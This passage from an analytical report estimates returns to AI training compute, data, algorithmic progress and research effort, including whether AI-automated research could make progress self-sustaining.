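As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the 20-token rule is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. It ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is about two operations per parameter for every token. A developer who expects heavy use can reduce that compute by training a smaller model on more text. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model half Chinchilla's size would reach the same loss on 2.6 times as much text. Training would take 30% more compute, but each answer would then take half as much. Training compute rises quickly if the model shrinks further. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size would need about 21 times as much text and five times the training compute. Developers already train small models on far more text than the 20-token rule prescribes. The 7-billion-parameter model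 in Merrill and colleagues' test, for example, had about 850 training tokens per parameter.

Developers can also spend more compute at run time by letting a model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits this technique with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

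To compare inference compute with training compute, Cunningham and colleagues model useful AI labour as K × C^γ, where K is inference compute and C is e^ECI, with ECI being the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They infer from a 2023 Epoch AI study that γ is between about 0.15 and 0.3, which makes one more ECI point equivalent to 16% to 35% more inference compute. If ten times the training compute adds 15 ECI points, it is equivalent to multiplying inference compute by between 9 and 90. If it adds only 9 points, the range is about 4 to 16. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimate of γ is out of date and combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

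Near the lower end of the first range, training and inference compute trade one for one, so doubling one makes up for halving the other. Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model and expects to spend $400 million running it. Doubling the training compute would halve the compute needed per answer at the same quality, cutting the total from $500 million to $400 million. At this exchange rate, the total is lowest when spending on training and inference is equal. A model with more users should therefore get more training and use less compute per answer. How much the developer should spend in total also depends on what customers will pay.

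### Reinforcement learning

Models learn to use long reasoning well mainly through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that little has been published on the scaling laws for this training or on how much compute developers spend on it. The public therefore has no formula like Hoffmann and colleagues' for one of the main ways laboratories now improve their models.

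Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 8 points more per year than for non-reasoning models. If a tenfold increase in ordinary training compute adds 15 points, developers would have had to multiply that compute by a further 3.4 every year to gain the extra 8 points. If it adds 9 points, the factor is nearly 8. But these are total gains, and nobody outside the laboratories can calculate the gain per dollar spent. They also combine the effects of discovering the technique, using compute for reinforcement learning, and generating longer answers at run time.

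The discovery happens only once, so if it accounts for most of the gain, the next dollar will buy less than the average dollar has so far. A slowdown in the ECI would be evidence for this, but there was no sign of one by November 2026.

### Limits on data

Under the refitted law, the optimal number of training tokens grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute needs about ten times the text. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, the demand for text at least doubles every year.

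If the supply of training data ran out at the size of Chinchilla's training set, the developer could only make the model larger. The data penalty, which was nearly half of Chinchilla's reducible loss, would not shrink.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss left, balanced growth | Reducible loss left, text fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 66% | 71% |
| 100× | 44% | 58% |
| 1,000× | 29% | 53% |
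| No limit | 0% | 48% |

The shortage of text only slightly reduces the gain from the first tenfold increase, but it cuts the gain from the third by about two-thirds. Economists call such inputs complements, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) calculates an elasticity of substitution of about 0.76 between parameters and data, where anything below 1 indicates complements.

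Researchers disagree about how soon a shortage of data will matter. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that a shortage of data or energy could slow progress before 2030. However, the scaling law treats every token as new and equally useful, and developers have ways to get more from the text they have. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has worked like an increase in the supply of data, in which case data need not become a bottleneck. They also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress consists of better data.

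Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering out poor text gives a one-time boost, but they expect the material for later stages of training, such as problems with checkable answers, to be easier to expand. AI systems could help to produce it. There are almost no public estimates of what laboratories spend on data, so the marginal return on data can't yet be compared with the return on chips.

### Can small spenders catch up?

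If each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, a laboratory with a huge budget might end up with little to show for it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make this argument with a simple model. A "meek" developer spends $1,000 on training every year. Better chips multiply the compute it gets by 1.4 a year, and better algorithms multiply the value of that compute by 2.8, so its effective compute grows 3.9-fold. The leader starts level and enjoys the same improvements, but also multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. With a compute exponent of 0.155, the gap in loss after t years, as a share of the reducible loss at the start, is

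3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)

The gap peaks at 24% after a little over three years. It then shrinks to 10% after ten years and just over 1% after twenty, because both developers are approaching the same floor. By the tenth year the leader is spending about $340 million. By the twentieth it would have to spend more than $100 trillion, so its spending growth must slow well before then. That would help the meek developer.

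In this account, people who only want to run a model catch up even sooner. Gundlach and colleagues use a ninefold yearly fall in the price of inference, so a fixed budget is soon enough to run a model as large as the leader's.

How soon the loss gap peaks depends on the exponent. It peaks after four and a half years with the 0.115 that Merrill and colleagues found for transformers, and after about ten with a much lower exponent from 2020. The gap eventually closes with each of these values.

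The choice of unit matters far more. Under the same assumptions from Gundlach and colleagues, the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the meek developer's grows by a factor of 3.57 every year. The gap in loss still closes, but at 6.5 ECI points per e-fold of effective compute, the gap in capability widens by about 8 points a year for as long as the leader's spending keeps growing. Time is a more neutral measure because it needs no capability scale. After ten years, the meek developer has the effective compute that the leader had after about five, and its lag keeps growing, reaching almost ten years after twenty.

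Whether the developer with less compute can catch up in practice then depends on whether small differences in loss matter. Gundlach and colleagues offer several reasons to think they eventually don't. For example, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so the two developers' scores converge as well. They acknowledge that this may only reflect the limits of the test. When they assume a task that requires several correct answers in a row, the leader keeps its advantage for longer, which suggests that convergence would come late for long projects.

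They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. The amount is inversely proportional to the gap in loss, so models become harder to tell apart as the gap shrinks. But even at a gap of 0.01, their formula gives only about 265 tokens, less than a page. An agent that writes thousands of pages produces far more text than the observer would need to detect the difference.

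The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best models on a commercial leaderboard. When they used parameter count as a proxy for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide a more recent comparison. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, according to Epoch AI. A separate Epoch AI estimate was three months, or about 7 points. In hacking and other cyber skills, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These lags are short but show no sign of shrinking. Some open-weight developers are also well-funded companies with large training budgets,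 so the comparison isn't limited to developers with small budgets. A fair test would track the best model that a fixed sum can train from scratch each year, but nobody has published one.

The argument also assumes that every model learns to predict the same human text, which is why they all approach the same floor. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning or for training on text written by models. A model that learns from its own attempts at a problem is not limited to imitating people, and its developer can keep paying for harder problems.

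## Returns to better algorithms, architectures and data

A developer with fixed training compute could still train a better model each year, because algorithms, architectures and data keep improving. Researchers express these improvements in units of compute to compare the return on better software with the return on more chips. Their estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.6 to 60 times. Much of the spread comes from differences in what they count as software and the scale at which they measure the gain.

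### Measuring a compute-equivalent gain

The cleanest measurement uses two loss curves, one for models trained with an old method and one for models trained with a new one. The researcher picks a target loss and finds how much compute each method needs to reach it. The compute-equivalent gain is the old method's compute divided by the new method's.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted such curves for the transformer and for the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that developers used for language before the transformer appeared in 2017. With T for training compute, and after subtracting a floor of 1.9 from the loss, the curves are

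LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 × T^(−0.067)

transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 × T^(−0.093)

Suppose the target is a reducible loss of 3. The LSTM needs (39.7/3)^(1/0.067), or about 5.5 × 10^16 operations. The transformer needs (86.2/3)^(1/0.093), or about 4.8 × 10^15. The gain is the ratio of the two, about 11.

| Target reducible loss | LSTM compute | Transformer compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
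|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 5.5 × 10^16 | 4.8 × 10^15 | 11 |
| 2.5 | 8.4 × 10^17 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 25 |
| 2.0 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 3.8 × 10^17 | 62 |

These figures use the rounded constants from the published work. Gundlach and colleagues themselves report a gain of 29 for the middle target. The last row is well outside the range of their experiments.

The gain rises down the table because the transformer's curve is steeper. If the two exponents were equal, the curves would be parallel on a logarithmic chart and the gain would be the same at every target. Most estimates of yearly progress assume parallel curves.

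### Regression on past models

Few people retrain old models, so the best-known estimate relies on published results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with their prediction losses on standard texts. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and let the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of text grow with time:

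L = E + A/(N × e^(gt))^a + B/(D × e^(ht))^b

Here t is the model's date in years, and g and h are the yearly growth rates of efficiency in using parameters and text. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g + h. In the study's preferred fit, the compute needed for a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). It therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 each year, which people usually round to 3. Bengio and colleagues cite the same study but give the yearly factor as a range of 2 to 6.

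This rate implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023. No gain in the data reached even 10,000-fold, and Ho and colleagues warned against relying on the extrapolation. They also estimated that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so scale contributed more to effective compute than software did.

The regression assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that they clearly don't, and that they choose the size of their training runs based partly on the quality of their software. A laboratory with excellent algorithms might beat its rivals with a modest dataset, so the largest datasets would tend to belong to laboratories with weaker software. The regression would then underestimate the effect of data and attribute too much of the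 improvement to the passage of time. If the laboratories with the best software also have the most data, the error is reversed.

Whitfill simulated data with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when dataset size and software quality had a correlation of −0.5, and 16.5% when the correlation was +0.5. The available evidence suggests overestimation. Controlled experiments gave a data exponent b of about 0.37, while the regression gave about 0.04. The calculated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so as a first approximation it is about nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, the yearly gain would fall from 2.7 times to about 1.12 times. Whitfill cautions that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

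A second regression avoids part of this problem. Ho and colleagues (2025) took the average slope from their Llama comparison, 0.168 units of ability for each e-fold increase in compute, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to software. Ability at constant compute rose by 0.297 units a year, so a year of software progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

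That figure depends heavily on which Llama generation is used to estimate the slope. Llama 2 alone gives a yearly gain of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. A lower estimate of the return to scale implies a higher estimate of software progress, because more of the same observed improvement must then come from software.

### The least compute for a fixed score

A more direct approach is to choose a benchmark score and track the least training compute any model has used to reach it. The rate at which this minimum falls is the rate of progress. Scher (2025), in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this for models released between 2023 and 2025, at many score levels on a commercial capability index. The minimum compute fell by a median factor of 16 per year, and by a weighted average factor of about 60.

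The approach needs no formula linking compute to ability, but it assumes that the record-holders were the most efficient models of their time. If a few were not, the estimate can be far off. *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (Ho, 2026) compares GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4, which came out about a month earlier and performed similarly with five times the training compute. If that fivefold monthly gain continued for a year, it would compound to 5^12, or 244 million-fold. The estimate also depends on which score is used as the threshold. In image recognition, *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, a threefold gain per year, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months, a gain of about 250,000-fold per year.

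Scher calls the result "catch-up" progress. Unlike the regressions, it measures how little compute a follower needs to reproduce an ability that another developer has already achieved. Followers can use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. As Ho notes, an early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, but such figures leave out the compute used to train the teacher. A laboratory at the frontier has no better model to learn from, so it can't expect the same saving. The catch-up rate is therefore useful for judging how long a lead will last, but it overstates the leader's return on its next dollar of research.

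### Retraining old models

Experimenters can also take a modern model, replace one component with its older version, and retrain it to see how much more compute it needs to perform as well. They control what changes, so differences between laboratories don't affect the result. But they must assume that their list of innovations is complete, that they have tuned the old and new versions equally well, and that results from the small models they can afford to train hold for large ones.

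Gundlach and colleagues used this method to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. In small transformers, they varied the activation function (the rule for turning a unit's inputs into its output), the encoding of word order, the normalisation that keeps signals within a steady range, the schedule for training step sizes, and the optimiser that adjusts the parameters. Most of these changes gave less than a twofold gain.

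The gains also overlapped. The separate estimates, including the one for the switch from LSTM to transformer, multiply to a 21.7-fold gain, but the researchers measured a 7.9-fold gain when they made all the changes together. They then included published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. This brought the total to about 76-fold and left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

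They found most of the missing gain by varying the scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. In the paper's first version, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. The revised version gives 7.9 and 29 for similar points. A "retro" transformer without four later improvements had nearly the same exponent as the modern one, 0.089 against 0.093, so those improvements gave roughly the same gain at every size.

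Extending the first version's curves to 10^23 operations gave a total gain of more than 20,000 times, or 2.23 times a year. The revised version stops at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the compute it assumes for a notable model in 2023, and breaks the gain down as follows.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 operations | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and training text | 3.7 | 16% |
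| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The rebalancing is the 2022 correction that led to Chinchilla. Both it and the transformer bring larger gains at larger scales, and together they account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The total is equivalent to 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023, and is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000. In their regression, the transformer's gain was only about 7 times, almost regardless of scale.

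The total is very uncertain because it comes from extending curves by about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, with both curves still passing through the measured losses at 10^16 operations, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also put far less effort into scaling LSTMs than transformers, so better tuning might narrow the gap. However, the two scale-dependent changes keep a majority share throughout the tested range.

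Later work suggests that scale may matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found the gain grows with compute. Their estimates of its size differ widely. One estimates a gain of 7 times at 10^22 operations, and the other 20 times at 10^20.

### What a steeper curve is worth

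How much a new architecture is worth, and to whom, depends on whether its scaling curve is parallel to the old one. If the curves are parallel, the gain is constant. A constant gain of 2 halves the cost of reaching a given loss, whether the old method would have cost $1 million or $1 billion, and a developer can measure it with one cheap experiment. The percentage return on further compute doesn't change, so the developer can value the architecture and the chips separately.

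Now suppose the new curve is steeper, with the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues found for the LSTM and the transformer. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

gain ∝ T^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = T^0.28

where T is the compute that the old architecture would have needed. The gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in T. An architecture that halves the cost of a $1 million run would cut the cost of a $1 billion run by a factor of 14, to about $73 million. It also raises the return on chips. Ten times the compute removes 14% of an LSTM's reducible loss but 19% of a transformer's.

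In this case, the accumulated gain A in the formula for effective compute depends on T. Measured against the LSTM, 1% more transformer compute gives 1.39% more effective compute. A researcher who assumes the curves are parallel will record the extra 0.39% as software progress, even if nobody has invented anything since the transformer.

The measured rate of efficiency improvement depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever more compute and no other changes. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve at all compared with ordinary transformers, assuming its gain over them is a constant twofold.

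If training budgets stopped growing, much of the measured progress in algorithms would stop too. Using the paper's earlier figures, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025, with compute growing as it did, to a 155-fold gain with compute held at 10^18 operations. Holding compute constant lengthens the doubling time for efficiency from about 7 months to about 13, and most of the remaining gain comes from the switch to the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which effective compute is min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is compute. Better algorithms then help only while A is below T, after which a developer must buy more compute to benefit from further ideas.

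They also suggest that new algorithms may have worked better at large scales because developers were scaling up and looked for ideas that suited those scales. If so, a laboratory with a fixed budget might find improvements for its own scale faster than the past rate would indicate. Forethought adds that larger budgets may reveal improvements that nobody could have noticed at smaller ones, so the past rate is a weak guide and could be too low or too high.

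Small developers gain less from steeper curves. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, a decade of algorithmic progress may have been equivalent to only about a 20-fold increase in compute, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware under Moore's law. Steeper curves also make research more expensive, because an idea that looks mediocre in a small test may be excellent in a large one. To account for this, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted a separate training recipe and scaling law for each of several architectures. Some changes did steepen the curve, but the largest gain was only a factor of 1.55 at 10^20 operations. The transformer's slope advantage over the LSTM may therefore be unusual.

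### Better data

Regressions may also count better training text as algorithmic progress. The method in Ho et al. (2024) cannot tell whether a model learns more from the same text or is trained on better text. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress*, argues that better data explains most of the gain. Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to larger datasets aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Laboratories have also moved from barely filtered web pages to synthetic text and examples written by paid experts. Two suppliers of such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

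Millidge admitted that the argument rested on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposed testing it by training old and new model recipes on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this test in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data*. They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations with up to 10^19 operations. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

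Over the six years, better data brought a 12.0-fold gain (1.51 times a year) and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain (1.24 times a year). Together they brought about a 15-fold gain (1.57 times a year), far below the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would give. Patel and Han call the two kinds of improvement mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in units of compute, however, the gains overlap heavily, so a developer that already has excellent data should expect less from a new recipe than the separate figures suggest.

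This is the best direct evidence for Millidge's view, but it covers only small models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has limited capacity and must use it on good text, while a large one may be able to absorb poor text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which forces developers of large models to repeat it many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but did harm once compute was large enough. Small experiments may therefore overstate the gains from filtering, but they may understate the gains from better architectures. Many architectural improvements exist to keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that a small experiment cannot detect.

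The measured gain from better data also depends on the choice of benchmarks. In Patel and Han's experiment, models trained on the Pile, a varied dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, scored worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, perhaps because such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A programming test might have reversed the order. Better data is often better only for particular tasks, so a compute-equivalent gain measured on one set of tasks may not apply to the work a customer wants done.

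Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same dataset, so their results don't contradict the data explanation. They cite a paper that found most historical web datasets were within a factor of three in efficiency, although that paper claimed a tenfold gain for its own dataset. Ho thinks data and scale-dependence both played important parts. Models kept improving during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by steeper curves. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

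Nanochat, a small training project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, provides an informal check. It trains a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, compared with about $43,000 for training GPT-2 in 2019. *The Nature of LLM Algorithmic Progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that this 600-fold saving might come from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), code that makes fuller use of the chips (2.5), and better data (8). The split is a guess, but it shows how several modest improvements can multiply into a large fall in cost.

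Patel and Han's datasets are mostly selections from the same archive of web pages, and better selection can improve the data only up to a limit. Synthetic text and expert examples might extend the gains from better data, but Patel and Han did not test them.

### Post-training and the overall rate

Almost all of these measurements concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, many of the largest improvements have come from post-training, especially reinforcement learning. In February 2026, Ho tried to estimate software progress from all sources. Counting all training compute, he put it at about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. He based this on his judgement of earlier studies, not a new measurement, and said his estimate might change from day to day.

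| Estimate | Coverage | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Retrained models, 2019–2025, up to 10^19 operations | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 (one standard deviation) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Retrained models, extrapolated, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 (exponent gap ±25%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Regression on pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.5–64 (95%, with later data) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Regression on benchmark ability, mostly pretraining | 6 | 1–50 (across model families) |
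| Ho (2026) | Judgement, all training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| Scher | Least compute for a fixed score, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 (80%, around an overall guess of 20) |

The low figures come from experiments that exclude post-training and, in Patel and Han's case, large scales. The high figures include distillation and reasoning models and rely on benchmarks that developers may have trained their models to do well on. The narrow ranges at the top reflect only some of the uncertainty in those experiments, so they don't show that the low figures are more reliable. Other fields and measures give rates close to the 2024 regression. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a yearly gain of about 2.5 for image recognition, and one of 3.2 for the cost of running language models after allowing for cheaper hardware.

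Post-training could account for the difference between 3 and 10 times a year. Ho lists an estimate that early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks as much as roughly ten times more training compute would have, and Epoch AI's *AI Software Progress* describes them as comparable to the transformer on at least some tests. Spread over two years, a tenfold gain is 3.2 times a year, and multiplying this by 3 for pretraining gives about 10. But this was a one-off gain, and reasoning models offset part of the saving in training compute by using much more compute for each answer. Anthropic has also informally put post-training progress at 3 times a year, without giving its reasoning.

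Reinforcement learning may be scale-dependent too. A model has to solve some problems by itself before training can reinforce its successes, so the method works badly on small models. The choice of algorithm can also change how quickly performance improves with compute. Epoch AI's *How Persistent Is the Inference Cost Burden* cites an experiment in which a newer method improved more than twice as fast with compute as an older one. Both findings suggest that the return on a better post-training algorithm depends on the size of the model and how much the developer spends on reinforcement learning. Without published figures for that spending, the overall rate of progress remains a guess. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work on software progress contained no newer estimate than Ho's.

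## Returns to research effort, by people and by AI

Economists measure returns to research effort by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the effort. Yearly rates of software progress are not enough, because tripling efficiency in a year is a good return for a research team that stayed the same size but a poor one for a team that grew tenfold. The same comparison lets economists study what happens when AI systems supply some of the effort.

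### The idea production function

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A be software efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, and let R be research effort. Then

yearly increase in A = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ describes how well extra effort adds up. At λ = 1, twice the effort brings twice the improvement, while a lower value means that researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 0, the same effort brings the same percentage gain every year, however good the software already is. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

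g_A = R^λ / A^β

If this rate is steady, the top and bottom of the fraction must be growing equally fast, so λ × g_R = β × g_A, where g_R is the growth rate of effort. Rearranging gives the return to research:

r = g_A / g_R = λ / β

An analyst can therefore find r from two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is 1. If efficiency triples while effort doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, about 1.6. This method fails when the pace of progress is changing, which is when people most want to use it.

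Even when r is fairly high, the percentage growth in efficiency slows if the research budget stays fixed. If λ and β are both 1 and a laboratory freezes its research effort after years of tripling efficiency annually, efficiency then rises by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. Three years after the freeze, it is 4.3 times its starting level, compared with 27 times if it had kept tripling.

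*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that β is well above zero in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, meaning that they need ever more research to keep growing at the same rate. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) and *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimated the relationship between research effort and progress for software and AI algorithms. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both suggest, in line with Bloom's work, that software progress slows down when research effort is held fixed.

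Effort need not stay fixed if AI systems do the research. In the extreme case, they do all of it, and doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. Effort then rises in proportion to A, and progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. A modest difference in r, say between 0.8 and 1.2, would therefore determine whether progress accelerates in a fully automated laboratory, though it would matter little in one staffed by people.

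### Adding up research effort

Cunningham and colleagues build research effort from human researchers (L), experimental compute (E) and AI labour (K), the inference compute on which AI systems do research. Its growth rate is an average of the growth rates of these inputs, weighted by their shares S of research spending:

g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

As before, spending shares are the right weights only if the laboratory divides its budget well. Suppose researchers take 30% of the budget and their number grows 2.5-fold a year, experiments take 60% and grow 3.3-fold, and AI labour takes 10% and grows tenfold. The geometric mean of these growth factors, weighted by budget share, implies that effort grows 3.4-fold a year.

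Only some of the figures needed to measure research effort are public. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, though they include people who do no research. The total supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. Almost nothing is public about AI labour, though OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has recently grown much faster than staff and chip numbers indicate, analysts who leave out AI labour will overestimate r, the returns to research effort.

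Total research spending, adjusted for changes in input prices, also gives a measure of growth in research effort. If spending triples while the average price of inputs falls by 10%, effort grows 3.3-fold. But no ready-made price index suits AI research, because the price of compute falls quickly while researchers' pay does not.

### Can AI researchers make up for scarce chips?

The weighted average is reliable for small changes. For large ones, the outcome depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. If the two matter equally at the start and AI multiplies research labour by 100 while experimental compute stays fixed, research effort rises about 30-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, it almost doubles, and adding more labour can never raise it beyond double.

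Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from how AI companies changed their mix of researchers and compute as relative prices changed. The result depended on how large they assumed a useful experiment has to be. If the size stays the same from year to year, the companies bought far more experiments per researcher as compute got cheaper, and the two inputs look like good substitutes. If experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve, much of the extra compute went into making each experiment bigger, and the inputs look like strong complements. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and the data are poor, so the result is inconclusive.

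A laboratory could measure the returns to labour and compute by giving its teams random amounts of each, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour in place of human labour. They also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### When progress feeds itself

Cunningham and colleagues use these pieces to make Yudkowsky's factor k measurable. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs, such as staff or training compute. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capability reaching infinity in finite time. Fully automating research would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because improvements could become harder to find faster than the machines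 get better at finding them.

Let c be the gain in ECI points from an e-fold rise in A, and let u be the proportional rise in research effort that one more ECI point brings. When A rises by 1%, capability rises by c hundredths of a point, effort by u × c percent, and the flow of discoveries by λ × u × c percent. Meanwhile further improvements become β percent harder to find. Growth speeds up if the gain exceeds the drag, so that λ × u × c > β. Dividing by β gives the condition

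r × u × c > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 by assuming that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. They set c to 6.5, the slope from their regression of ECI scores on training compute. The condition then holds if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

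They estimate what a point has been worth by looking back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, nobody had shown convincingly that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a survey for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. The product r × u × c is then 0.56, a little over half of what the condition requires.

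### How firm is the verdict?

The threshold depends heavily on the rate of software progress. Ho's estimate for all kinds of training was tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that rate and leaving the other inputs unchanged raises r from 1 to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the same 9% exceeds it. The threshold also depends on c. The comparison within Meta's Llama generations suggested a slope of about 4 points instead of 6.5, which raises the threshold.

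| Software progress per year | ECI points per e-fold (c) | Threshold for u | Productivity gain over 16 points that would meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.5 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3 times | 4 | 25% | 55-fold |
| 10 times | 6.5 | 7% | 3.2-fold |
| 10 times | 4 | 12% | 6.7-fold |

A fourfold gain exceeds the threshold only in the third row, which combines figures from different periods. The tenfold rate is an estimate for 2026, while the threefold growth in effort comes mostly from years before coding agents were useful. If effort now grows fivefold a year, r is 1.4 and the threshold is about 11%, which a fourfold gain doesn't meet.

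The fourfold gain is also probably too high. The staff who reported it were estimating their own productivity gain, which is complicated to estimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. Only four of 18 people surveyed about the same model thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

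METR's own survey of technical workers separated working faster from producing more value. Reported gains ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, though METR (2026) warns that respondents find such questions hard to answer accurately. A twofold gain over 16 points is only 4% per point. Meeting the condition at that level, with c at 6.5, would require software efficiency to grow about 50-fold a year, the top of Ho's range.

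Another reason to lower the 9% is that the survey concerned people's own work, and people are only one input to research. If researchers account for a third of research spending, making them four times as productive raises total effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or 1.6, which is about 3% per point.

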